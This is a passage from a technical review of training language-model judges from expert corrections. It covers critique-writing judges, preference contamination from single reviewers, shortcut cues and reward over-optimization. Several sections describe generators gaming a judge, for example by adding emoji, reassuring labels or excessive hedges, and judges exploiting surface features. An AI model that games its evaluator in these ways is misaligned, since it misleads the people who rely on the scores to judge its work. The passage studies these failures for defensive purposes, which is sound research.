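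The weak result for random edits fits an earlier finding from *Can AI writing be salvaged?* In the blind ranking, the language model's edits had an average rank of 1.99 whether a writer or the model had picked the passages to change. For literary prose, writing a better sentence seems harder than finding the one to change. On general questions, however, Jin and colleagues' model was much better at fixing faults than at finding them.

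### Scoring stronger writing

LAMP contains only machine drafts and edits of them, so it gives a judge no examples of excellent prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues added 180 human-written paragraphs to the training data before using the judge to score stronger writing. They assigned scores by group, without having readers rate each paragraph: 10 for the 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, and 7.5 for the 80 that MFA students had published in literary magazines.

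The retrained judge gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9. Language models that wrote from a prompt of about 30 words had medians between 4.8 and 6.6. With detailed outlines, the newest models, such as GPT-4.5, scored about 7.0, while MFA students who wrote from the same outlines scored 8.6.

Chakrabarty and colleagues take the authors' high scores as evidence that the judge generalizes, since its training data included only five such authors. But a judge could produce the same results by learning that published human prose scores at least 7.5 and machine prose usually scores less. The judge needed the added paragraphs to score good human writing at all, but they make the gap between human and machine scores hard to interpret. Having several writers rate the same 180 paragraphs blind would have produced better training data.

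### Judges that write a critique first

The judges so far learned from edits and scores. LAMP has no written explanations, so Chakrabarty and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some, modelled on examples from two professional writers. They used these to train judges based on Llama 3.1 70B. The judge trained on pairs alone averaged 57.6% on the benchmark. Adding the explanations to its training input raised this to 70.2%, even though the test input had none. A judge trained to write an explanation before its verdict averaged 67.3%.

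In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta developed the second approach further. Their judge, Critic-RM, writes a critique of an answer, then uses both the answer and the critique to produce a score. The same model, Llama 3.1 70B, writes the training critiques, ten for each answer, and gives each critique a rough score for the answer. The researchers keep a pair of answers only if the answer people preferred has the higher average score. They then have the model select or summarize the best critiques.

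The training target combines two losses:

$$\lambda\,\ell_{\text{critique}} + (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{pair}}.$$

The first is the ordinary fine-tuning loss for writing the selected critiques, and the second is the Bradley–Terry loss. The weight $\lambda$ stays at 1 for the first pass through the data and falls to 0.1 during the second pass. The judge learns to write critiques before it learns to score because critique writing benefits from longer training, while scoring soon overfits.

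On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, Critic-RM scored 90.5%, compared with 86.4% for a standard reward model trained on the same preferences. Accuracy rose most on safety questions, from 83.8% to 94.1%, and fell slightly on easy chat questions. Averaging the scores from 32 critiques raised the overall result to 91.0% but required much more computation.

People supplied only the preferences in this experiment, so it shows that writing a critique helps a judge, but not that expert comments would help more. *Text2Grad* (2025) trains a judge to write a critique and then label individual passages of the answer as good or bad. This format would suit expert edits better, because an editor's changes already mark the passages that need work.

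### Yes-or-no principles from comments

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, turned the human comments in HelpSteer3 into questions that a judge can answer with yes or no. A language model read each comment, extracted the principles behind it and recorded whether the reviewed answer met each one. The specialist's comment on the trial summary, for example, might yield the principle "reports only measured outcomes", marked "no".

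In early versions of this process, the model often invented principles, so the researchers required it to quote the words in the comment that supported each one. They rejected any principle whose quotation didn't match the comment, and any that the answer only partly met.

The strictest filter kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same answer had raised a similar one. It reduced about 1.2 million principles to 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning. Three volunteers checked a sample, and a majority of them agreed with the extracted principle and answer 88.9% of the time.

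The judge receives the task, the answer and one principle, and learns to predict "Yes" or "No". Its score is

$$\log p(\text{Yes}) - \log p(\text{No}).$$

The researchers compared this judge with a Bradley–Terry model trained on preferences for the same prompts and answers. On RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which mostly test correctness, the new judge scored 83.6% and 76.3%, while the Bradley–Terry model scored 78.5% and 68.9%. The difference was smaller on a test of specific principles such as clarity and relevance, where the new judge scored 91.6% and the Bradley–Terry model scored 89.5%.

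Part of this gain came from giving the judge a principle suited to each category of question during the tests. When the researchers used "accuracy of information" for every question instead, the judge's scores fell to 81.9% on RM-Bench and 70.9% on JudgeBench, which were 3.4 and 2.0 points above the Bradley–Terry model's. Choosing a suitable principle is less of a problem in expert review, since a specialist can usually name what matters for a given kind of document.

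The agreement filter is harder to apply to correction records because most have only one reviewer. Loosening the filter nearly tripled the training data but lowered both scores, which suggests that principles from a single annotator are less reliable. With only one reviewer, a developer could instead keep the principles that the reviewer raises in several records.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

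A judge that guesses between two texts will be right half the time, so training on verdicts rewards many lucky guesses, along with whatever reasoning came before them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared judges' critiques with human ones on HelpSteer3 to measure how often a right verdict came with a flawed critique. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right answer, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on verdicts. Such mismatches were very rare in mathematics, where a wrong argument seldom leads to the right number.

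Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, give the example of two advertisements for an app called Tips, written for a user who had set a limit of 100 characters. Human annotators preferred the second advertisement because the first ran over the limit and left out the app's name. OpenAI's o3 chose it for the same reasons. The smaller o3-mini also chose it, but praised its emoji and the label stating that it was under 100 characters, and didn't check the length of either text. Across the whole test, the two models' verdicts were about equally accurate, but o3-mini matched the human reasons only about half as often. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the reasons people gave.

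Such a judge may do well on a test set and still be a poor guide for training a generator, since the generator can learn to add emoji and reassuring labels. Both teams therefore grade the judge's reasons against human comments.

Wang, Wang and colleagues have the judge write a critique and then a verdict, and reward it as follows:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong,} \\ 1 & \text{if only the verdict is right,} \\ 1+\lambda & \text{if the main reasons match too.} \end{cases}$$

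Here $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, and another language model decides whether the reasons match. The human comment makes this much easier. On 49 critiques that the researchers had checked by hand, GPT-5-mini was right 86% of the time when it compared the critique with the human one, and 49% of the time when it assessed the critique without the human one.

The gain over training on verdicts alone was modest. For the 7-billion-parameter judge, the seven reported test scores average 63.4% with the extra reward and 61.6% without it. The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, which doesn't match its individual scores. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 73.8% on HelpSteer3, but only from 65.4% to 65.8% on LitBench, a test of story preferences.

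The critiques improved more clearly, so a judge trained this way can also serve as a critic. When an editor model used its critiques to revise answers, 87.2% of the revised programs passed a coding test, compared with 82.3% when the editor used critiques from the judge trained on verdicts alone.

Wang, Liu and colleagues use a stricter reward, which gives 0 for a right verdict with no matching reasons. They split each human comment into separate reasons and have the judge list its own in order of importance. If the verdict is right, the reward is the average precision of the list, which is higher when matching reasons come early. For example, if the reviewer gave four reasons and the judge's first and third match two of them, the reward is $(1/1 + 2/3)/4$, or about 0.42. If the matches come fourth and fifth instead, it is $(1/4 + 2/5)/4$, or about 0.16. *R-Align* (2026) uses a simpler rule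 that gives 1 if the verdict is right and a second model approves the reasoning, and 0 otherwise.

The stricter reward raised accuracy to 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, about 3 and 7 points higher than training on verdicts alone, which also made the judge's reasons diverge from the human ones. With the stricter reward, the share of human reasons that the judge recovered rose from 25% to 37%.

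Most stored verdicts come without comments. When Wang, Wang and colleagues added the bonus only where comments existed, the judge did worse than one trained on verdicts alone, probably because the two parts of the data rewarded the same behaviour differently. They fixed this by training a second model on the commented records to predict the bonus for the rest. This model has to keep learning while the judge trains, because its predictions become less accurate as the judge's critiques change.

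All three rewards score only the judge's written reasons, which may not be what determined its verdict. They also treat the reviewer's list as complete. A judge that notices a real fault the reviewer missed gets no reward for it, and may lose some because the extra reason lowers its precision. A judge also gets more reward for matching the reviewer's preferences, such as an objection to semicolons.

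## When a judge learns the reviewer instead of the task

Suppose one editor, who dislikes semicolons, wrote all the corrections used to train a judge. The judge will mark down semicolons as well as false claims. It will also do well in testing if the same editor scored the test drafts, because the editor will have marked down semicolons there too. A second editor may find the judge much less accurate, and a generator trained against the judge may learn to avoid semicolons instead of errors.

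### Quality, preference and noise

When reviewer $j$ scores draft $i$ for the $k$th time, we can split the score into three parts:

$$s_{ijk} = q_i + p_{ij} + e_{ijk}.$$

Here $q_i$ is the draft's quality, which competent reviewers would agree on, $p_{ij}$ is the individual reviewer's preference, and $e_{ijk}$ is noise, such as the effect of a tiring day. The formula assumes that the developer has corrected for each reviewer's overall strictness, as the LAMP researchers did by standardizing the writers' scores.

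Suppose the parts are independent and have variances $V_q$, $V_p$ and $V_e$. If one reviewer scores the same drafts twice, the covariance between the two sets of scores is $V_q + V_p$. If two reviewers score the drafts once each, the covariance is only $V_q$. A developer with both covariances can subtract the second from the first to find $V_p$. With only one reviewer, the developer can't separate $V_p$ from $V_q$, even by collecting scores on more drafts, because each score includes quality and preference only as a sum.

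For example, suppose the quality variance $V_q$ is 1, the preference variance $V_p$ is 0.5, and repeated scoring has averaged the noise away. A judge that perfectly copies one reviewer has a correlation of 1 with that reviewer, $1/\sqrt{1.5}$, or 0.82, with quality, and $1/1.5$, or 0.67, with a second reviewer. If the judge instead copies the average of four independent reviewers, the preference variance falls to $0.5/4$, and the correlation with quality rises to $1/\sqrt{1.125}$, or 0.94.

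Averaging removes only the preferences that differ between reviewers. Suppose all the reviewers share a bias towards longer drafts, with a variance of 0.2, and reviewer-specific preference has a variance of 0.3. A judge that copies one reviewer still correlates 0.82 with quality, but two reviewers now correlate 0.80 with each other instead of 0.67, so the data look more reliable than before. A judge that copies the average of four reviewers reaches only 0.89, and adding more reviewers cannot raise this above 0.91. For example, four graduates of the same writing programme could agree closely because they share its preferences, and a judge trained on their reviews could learn those preferences too.

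Pooling several language-model judges has the same limit. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four such judges with two clinicians on 50 answers. All four were more lenient than the stricter clinician, so averaging their verdicts would not remove the leniency. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists and language models compared the same AI-written answers. The models' rankings of the AI tools correlated with the specialists' rankings at an average of 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.07 for a pool of judges. A shared bias would explain why pooling didn't help, though the pool may also have included some weak judges.

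### How much experts disagree

The best recent measurements of disagreement between expert reviewers come from medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's answer met a given criterion. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas also removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, which lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Excluding the harshest reviewers would therefore do very little to reduce disagreement.

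Preference may still matter. One physician may want more warnings in an answer and another fewer, while both approve the same share of answers overall. The remaining 81.8% of the variance includes such preferences, noise, and real differences between the answers, because the statistical model has no term for the individual case. The disagreement rate gives a rough way to separate the differences between answers from preference and noise. If two yes-or-no verdicts on the same case differ 22.5% of the time, the variance within a case is about half of that, or 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. Preference and noise together then make up about three fifths of the variance, and two physicians' verdicts correlate at just under 0.4, well below the 0.67 in the invented example.

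We can't tell how much of that three fifths is preference, because no physician graded the same case twice. Noise could be a large part of it. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who saw a borderline case again repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information that someone could have supplied. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the medicine was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. Giving reviewers the full source material should therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, but these categories explain only about 3% of it.

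Agreement also varies a lot between tasks. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gathered physicians' scores from seven studies of clinical reasoning. When nearby scores counted as agreement, physicians agreed with each other on 67% of answers in one diagnostic task and 95% in a task about managing patients' treatment. A developer can't assume that an agreement rate from one task applies to another, even within medicine.

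### Standards that change during the review

Reviewers also change their standards as they work. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) observed nine software practitioners building automatic checks for a language model's output. The model had to pick out well-known people and organizations from tweets and describe each in a sentence. The participants marked outputs as good or bad, and a program used those marks to choose among candidate checks.

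Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". Participants added criteria when they found a new kind of fault, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them at first rejected any output in which an extracted name wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. Several participants went back to change earlier marks. Another twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks, without believing it was bad.

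A reviewer's early and late scores don't measure the same $q_i$. A judge trained on both learns a mixture of the two standards, which may match neither. The problem may not go away as the reviewer gains experience, because a new generator makes new kinds of mistakes. For this reason, Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria never fully settle.

The study was small, participants had at most 40 minutes to use the tool, and the researchers didn't measure how much drift would harm a trained judge. Specialists who have applied the same standards for years may drift less. Still, it takes little effort to date every record and have reviewers read some drafts, at least 20 by one participant's suggestion, before their scores count. Having reviewers rescore a few old drafts would also help. Changes after a week are mostly noise, while a consistent shift after six months suggests that the reviewer's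 standard has changed.

### Judges tied to one person

The semicolon example shows one of several ways a judge can be too narrow. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) introduced the test that researchers still recommend for this problem, which is to evaluate a model on examples from people whose work it hasn't seen. They studied three datasets of questions and sentences written by paid annotators. A few people had written most of each dataset, much as a few specialists may write most of a store of corrections.

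The researchers added the annotator's identity to each example they gave BERT, an early language model. Its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. It also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, but that gain could have been due to chance. BERT could also often identify who had written a question from the text alone, especially if that person had written many.

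The researchers then held out all the questions that certain annotators had written. On OpenBookQA, they did this for five groups of five people, and accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for about half the groups. Each group had written few questions, so the individual figures are imprecise, but accuracy dropped a lot for all five OpenBookQA groups.

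Geva and colleagues tested whether the held-out annotators had written harder questions. They took the most productive annotators one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of each person's questions into the training data. Accuracy on that person's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. A few examples of someone's writing wouldn't make hard questions easy, so the model must have been learning the person's habits.

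This experiment studied people who wrote questions, not people who scored drafts. It is still relevant to corrections because people also write revisions. A judge trained on one editor's revisions could learn to recognize and reward that editor's phrasing.

### Judges tied to one kind of draft

A judge can also fail when the drafts or the scoring method changes. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested four judges that other researchers had fine-tuned from open models. The first column below shows accuracy on the test set that came with JudgeLM, one of the four. The second shows results on multi-turn conversations, which none of the judges had trained on. The last shows the range of results across four test sets in which a correct answer competes with a wrong one that is more polished or more detailed. All figures are percentages.

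| Judge | JudgeLM's test set | Longer conversations | Polished wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4 | 48.7 | 23.1–46.8 |
| PandaLM | 66.4 | 55.2 | 16.5–42.6 |
| Auto-J | 77.8 | 51.7 | 20.9–46.8 |
| Prometheus | 54.2 | 53.2 | 17.4–32.6 |
| GPT-4 (prompted only) | 84.2 | 66.9 | 64.2–76.6 |

Prometheus was trained to score single answers, so for the first column the researchers had it score both answers and compared the scores. When it had to pick the better answer directly, its accuracy fell to 24.6%. Judges trained to compare pairs sometimes did well on each other's data, and Auto-J even beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test set. Changing the form of the task hurt accuracy more than changing the source of the answers.

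Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turned each judge into a "task-specific classifier" that had learned one decision and lost the ability to follow other instructions. Asking the judges about a particular quality, such as factual accuracy, gave about the same results as the original general prompt. They also trained a classifier about a twentieth the size of JudgeLM on JudgeLM's data, and it came within about a point of JudgeLM's accuracy, so the larger model's general abilities were contributing almost nothing.

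These judges came from 2023 models, and most had learned from the verdicts of GPT models instead of people. Later work partly confirms the findings:

- *Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges for Real-World Evaluation of Chart Models* (2025) trained a small judge to assess answers about charts. On descriptions of molecules, it did much worse than the model it came from, with GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard.
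- *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that most judges had trouble with answers from newer generators, and that all of them lost some accuracy on questions they hadn't seen in training.
- In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), fine-tuning improved small judges on both familiar and unfamiliar data. It made 70-billion-parameter judges better on familiar data and worse on unfamiliar data.
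- *JudgePanel* (2026) found that specially trained judges didn't consistently beat general models across four benchmarks.

In other studies, fine-tuning helped the judge. *Lost in Translation* (2026) fine-tuned a judge of answers about images on one benchmark, and its accuracy on another rose by 14%. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), fine-tuning cut a measure of unstable verdicts by 54% for a 3-billion-parameter judge, although a stable verdict can still be wrong. The evidence suggests that fine-tuning is most likely to help a small model, which has less general ability to lose.

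Buckley and colleagues provide the best evidence for fine-tuning on expert scores. Their judge, PrecepTron, is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a separate small set of trained weights for each scoring scheme. It was trained on 2 to 46 medical cases per task, and its agreement with the physicians rose on all five tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points. For the most detailed scheme, which awards up to 19 points, training on 93 scored answers to just two cases raised agreement from 46% to 61%. GPT-5 reached 30%, Claude Opus 4.6 28% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 68%. Putting five scored examples in the untrained model's prompt was much less reliable, and on one task it reduced agreement from 76% to 67%.

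A fine-tuned judge can match or beat much larger models at the task it trained on. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' findings, since PrecepTron needs new weights for each scoring scheme. However, Buckley and colleagues held out medical cases but not physicians, so they didn't test whether the judge had learned individual physicians' preferences. They acknowledge that it inherits the preferences and biases of the physicians who supplied the scores.

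### Judges that recognize the editing

When corrections are stored as pairs of an original and its revision, the revision is always the preferred version. If the revisions share a superficial feature, such as shorter sentences or the absence of a phrase that the generator overuses, a judge can use that feature to pick the revision without assessing quality. WQRM, a writing judge, may be doing this, given its uneven benchmark results.

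The last column of the table shows how much such shortcuts can mislead a judge. All four fine-tuned judges chose the polished wrong answer more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. Huang and colleagues suggest that the judges' high scores on their own test sets may also depend on surface features.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found an even larger effect. The judges had to identify the step at which a recorded attempt at a task went wrong. After fine-tuning, they picked the annotated step in at least 310 of 311 test records. The researchers then changed where the recorded reasoning stopped, without touching the faulty step, and accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. Testing on ordinary records had not revealed the problem because this cue was present in all of them.

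A developer can check for a shortcut by removing the suspected cue from the training data. Buckley and colleagues worried that PrecepTron might give high scores to anything written in the style of an AI model. For one task, they retrained it on only human-written answers, compared its scores with the original model's, and found no evidence of this shortcut.

With corrections, one can also keep the editor's style but restore the error. In the trial summary, for example, the specialist's revision could become "In the trial the drug prevented strokes; blood pressure was not measured." If a judge with access to the trial report scores this as highly as the specialist's actual revision, it is responding to the style. Training data should also include drafts that the reviewer read and approved without changes, so that unedited text sometimes gets a high score.

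### What a soft prompt learns from three annotators

A developer who worries that fine-tuning will damage a judge's general abilities can train a soft prompt instead, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. A soft prompt is a short sequence of numerical vectors placed before the ordinary text. The model processes these vectors like words, although they don't correspond to any. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, training only 32 vectors.

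The data were 9,615 replies from shopping chatbots, plus 1,941 for testing. Three annotators had rated each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. The training target was the mean of the three ratings, rounded to a whole number. The researchers trained a separate soft prompt for each dimension on each of four models, two Qwen and two Llama, with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters.

Agreement with the annotators improved in all 12 combinations. It was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for systematic disagreement. The judge using the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model beat both OpenAI models in the comparison on every dimension. However, the researchers started each soft prompt in two ways and reported whichever did better on the test set. This slightly inflates the headline results, though most of the gains also appeared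 in repeated runs.

Many of the untrained judges did very badly for simple reasons. The smallest Qwen model had an alpha of −0.76 on bias, mainly because it gave almost every reply a low score. The soft prompt raised this to 0.75. The larger Llama model seems to have partly read the toxicity scale backwards, since reversing its scores raised its alpha from −0.54 to 0.39. Giving it the annotators' full written guidelines raised alpha to 0.64. The soft prompts also did better than the guidelines, but much of their improvement over the untrained judges probably came from learning how to use the scale.

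Janusko and colleagues also tested the toxicity prompts on 940 texts from ToxiGen, a dataset of short statements that other annotators had rated for toxicity. Agreement improved for all four models. The best model reached an alpha of 0.62 and the next best reached 0.41, while the two smallest models reached only modest agreement.

The test shows that the soft prompts learned more than the quirks of one set of shopping conversations, but not whether they learned toxicity or the first annotators' idea of it. A judge that had learned only which end of the scale means "toxic" would also improve on ToxiGen, since three of the four untrained judges had negative alphas there. The texts, the annotators and the format all changed at once, so the lower agreement could have come from any of them. Averaging three people's ratings had also removed part of each person's preference before training. Janusko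 and colleagues say they can't distinguish knowledge of the task from the annotators' behaviour based on their results.

### Tests and remedies

To separate these causes, a developer has to change one thing at a time:

| | Reviewers from the training data | New reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar topics and formats** | Ordinary test | Did the judge learn particular people? |
| **New topics or formats** | Did it learn a particular kind of draft? | Both at once, as with ToxiGen |

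Geva and colleagues recommend the top right cell, which developers leave out most often. It needs at least one competent reviewer whose scores never enter the training data. If the judge agrees with that reviewer about as well as the other reviewers do, preference isn't the main problem. A developer should also repeat the comparison for each criterion. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study in which the best of five language-model judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. It warns against assuming that a judge reliable on completeness is also reliable on safety.

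The arithmetic above favours using several reviewers, but they don't all have to score every draft. If four reviewers each score a random quarter of the drafts, a judge trained without reviewer identities will learn something close to their average. The assignment has to be random because if one reviewer handles all the cardiology notes and another all the dermatology notes, the judge can learn each person's preferences by topic. Measuring preference still requires some drafts scored by every reviewer, though this set can be small. With 50 shared drafts, a correlation of 0.67 between two reviewers has a standard error of about 0.08.

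*Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) adjusts a judge's verdicts to match one person's without retraining the judge. The method amounts to a lookup table that maps each of the judge's labels to the label the person most often gave the same items. In one task, models labeled many health questions "non-serious" that a nurse had labeled "not medical". After the method learned this from up to 100 examples, Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement with the nurse rose from 6% to 80%. A table learned on one test of coherence also improved agreement on three similar tests.

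Across 29 tasks, agreement rose by an average of 142%, but a few tasks with very low starting points account for much of that increase. On one of them, three quite different models all reached about 80% agreement, which suggests that the table was mostly returning the most common human label. The method also can't learn what a person likes, because the table converts any two drafts that the judge scores 4 to the same new score, even if the reviewer dislikes semicolons and only one draft is full of them.

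A judge needs both the text and the reviewer's identity to learn such preferences. Geva and colleagues' experiment suggests including the reviewer's name in the judge's input during training. The developer could then request one reviewer's predicted score or average the predictions for all reviewers. The experiment's results also suggest that a new reviewer might need to supply only a modest number of examples. None of the work described here has tested this on expert corrections.

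A reviewer's written reasons can show whether they objected to a semicolon or a false claim, so a second reviewer can say whether they share the objection without scoring the whole draft. Asking for reasons may also make the reviewer's own standards more consistent. Two participants in Shankar and colleagues' study graded outputs before writing any criteria, and both valued having to explain why an output was bad. The evidence that reasons make a judge less specific to one reviewer is otherwise indirect. For example, in NVIDIA's work on yes-or-no principles, judges did better when the training data included only principles that several annotators had raised.

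Huang and colleagues sent GPT-4 the half of the cases on which JudgeLM, a fine-tuned judge, was least confident. Average accuracy on four test sets rose from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to the 78.9% that GPT-4 achieved alone. For expert work, a person could review the uncertain cases instead. Getting a second opinion on uncertain cases helps with unfamiliar drafts but not with preferences the judge has learned from its reviewer, because a judge trained by an editor who hates semicolons will be very confident in its judgments about them.

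### When one reviewer's taste is the target

Sometimes the developer wants the judge to learn one person's preferences, which the analysis so far treats as contamination. A magazine may want every article to follow its style editor's rules, and someone with a personal writing assistant wants drafts that suit their own taste. The target is then $q_i + p_{ij}$ for one reviewer $j$, and averaging over other people makes the judge worse. With the variances from the invented example, a judge that perfectly copied the average of four other reviewers would correlate 0.77 with this person's scores, while a judge that measured only quality would correlate 0.82.

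van den Burg and colleagues designed their method to match either an individual or a group for this reason. Buckley and colleagues also see a use for a judge that reproduces one panel's standards, since researchers can then compare new models with old ones by the same standard. They suggest that others could replace the panel with specialists or local physicians and see whether a study's conclusions change, though they haven't tried it.

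I find this view convincing for style but much less so for facts. A doctor who likes short notes doesn't want the assistant to leave out an allergy, even if the doctor has overlooked such omissions before. A developer could train one judge on the individual's edits for tone, length and layout, and another on several reviewers' verdicts for accuracy and completeness. The comments make this possible because they show which kind of fault each edit was meant to fix.

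The developer still has to test a personal judge on new topics and recent drafts, since one person's corrections may cover a narrow range and their taste may change. House style is a harder case than a personal assistant because the magazine will eventually replace its editor. It will then need to know which of the judge's rules reflect its house style and which reflect the old editor's taste, and it can find out only if someone else has reviewed some of the same articles.

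## Training a generator against a judge while experts keep correcting

A judge can agree closely with an expert on stored drafts and still fail when a developer uses it to train a generator. Suppose most of a specialist's stored corrections tone down trial summaries that claim too much. A judge trained on them learns that adding a cautious word such as "may" improves a sentence, as it does in nearly every stored draft. The generator then learns to add cautious words, until it writes that a drug "may possibly have appeared to lower" blood pressure. The judge still scores this highly because the specialist never reviewed a summary with too many hedges. Testing the judge on stored drafts won't reveal the problem, because the old generator that wrote them didn't hedge too much.

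A developer can keep the expert involved during training. The expert comments on the generator's newest drafts, the developer updates the judge, and training continues.

### How over-optimization develops

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a generator can train against a judge before quality falls. The experiments needed far more verdicts than people could supply, so a large "gold" judge replaced the human annotators. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller judges learned from 90,000 of them. When a generator trained against one of the smaller judges, the gold judge's score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller judge's score kept rising.

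For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $d$ measures how far the generator has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant $\beta$ reflects how quickly the judge becomes less reliable as the drafts change. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the score peaks at about 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7 and falls to 0.85 when $d$ reaches 5.4.

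Larger judges and more training data both made the fall less severe. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The judges were GPT-3 models, so this threshold may not apply to current models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data. A developer therefore can't calculate from this work how many corrections a judge needs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, so training without a separate judge doesn't avoid the problem.

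Gao and colleagues also worked out what fresh verdicts might achieve. If the developer splits the same distance into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new judge before each one, the formula becomes

$$R(d) = d\,\bigl(\alpha - \beta \log (d/k)\bigr).$$

With two rounds, the example's score at $d = 5.4$ is 2.7 instead of 0.85. This assumes each new judge guides the generator from its new position as well as the first judge did from the start.

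Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds and got less encouraging results. They also used a large judge in place of people, and their generator had only 410 million parameters. Over-optimization shrank over four rounds but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains became smaller after the third. Training each new judge on all the verdicts so far and restarting the generator from its original version each round worked best. Generators that continued from an over-optimized version often failed to recover, so developers should save earlier versions.

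### A loop with written comments

Ye and Benton's experiment is the closest to expert review, because their judges learned from long written comments. Their basic loop has four steps:

1. Train the generator against the judge.
2. Pause training and have the expert comment on the generator's current drafts.
3. Update the judge with those comments, either by changing its prompt or by fine-tuning it.
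4. Resume training against the updated judge.

In the first task, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words on suggested topics. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for research on AI alignment and planned the best first experiment that would take about a week. The roughly 360 proposals came from two training programmes for alignment researchers. In each task, the judge started as a copy of the generator.

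In place of human experts, Claude Opus 4.1 commented on the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 on the plans, and both gave scores out of 100. The gap in ability between these models and the generators was meant to resemble the gap between a human expert and a model in training.

Ye and Benton first measured how much the generators could improve when the expert scored every attempt. Stories gained 39 points and plans gained 18. The researchers then reported each cheaper method's result as the **performance gap recovered**:

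$$\frac{\text{score after training} - \text{starting score}}{\text{score with the expert grading every attempt} - \text{starting score}}.$$

A method that raised the stories by 19.5 points would therefore recover 50%. The top of the scale isn't a true maximum, because the researchers stopped those runs by hand when the generator's outputs began to become too similar. The scale also uses the expert model's score as the measure of quality, and no person checked whether the stories or plans had improved.

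Training against the original judge, which had the same grading instructions as the expert, recovered 8% of the gap on stories and 39% on plans. Over-optimization began within a few hundred steps. Even these results depended on the expert, who scored drafts every 50 to 100 steps so that the researchers could keep the version from just before the decline. Without those checks, a developer could easily have kept a worse version.

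### Rubrics and examples in the judge's prompt

The easiest way to update the judge is to change its instructions. For each update, the expert model wrote 20 rubrics (sets of guidelines for grading stories). The researchers kept the three that agreed best with the expert on a separate set of 800 drafts and averaged their scores. They then trained the generator, and after every 50 steps the expert scored 100 drafts. If its scores had fallen significantly, the expert wrote new rubrics.

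After four rounds and about 3,000 expert reviews, this method had recovered up to 35% of the gap on stories. Having the expert grade everything took roughly 50 times as many reviews. A person spending five minutes on each draft would need 250 hours to do 3,000 reviews. However, most of the reviews were used to choose between rubrics and check for over-optimization, which require only scores, and a human expert could give those faster than comments.

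Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. In later rounds, even with new rubrics, the judge gave almost every story close to full marks, so the generator had little difference in scores to learn from. Ye and Benton conclude that a judge becomes harder to correct through its prompt once a generator has trained against it.

On plans, rubrics recovered about 35%, no better than the judge's original instructions. Haiku 4.5 was already a better judge of plans than Qwen3-8B was of stories, so it may have had less to gain from explicit guidance.

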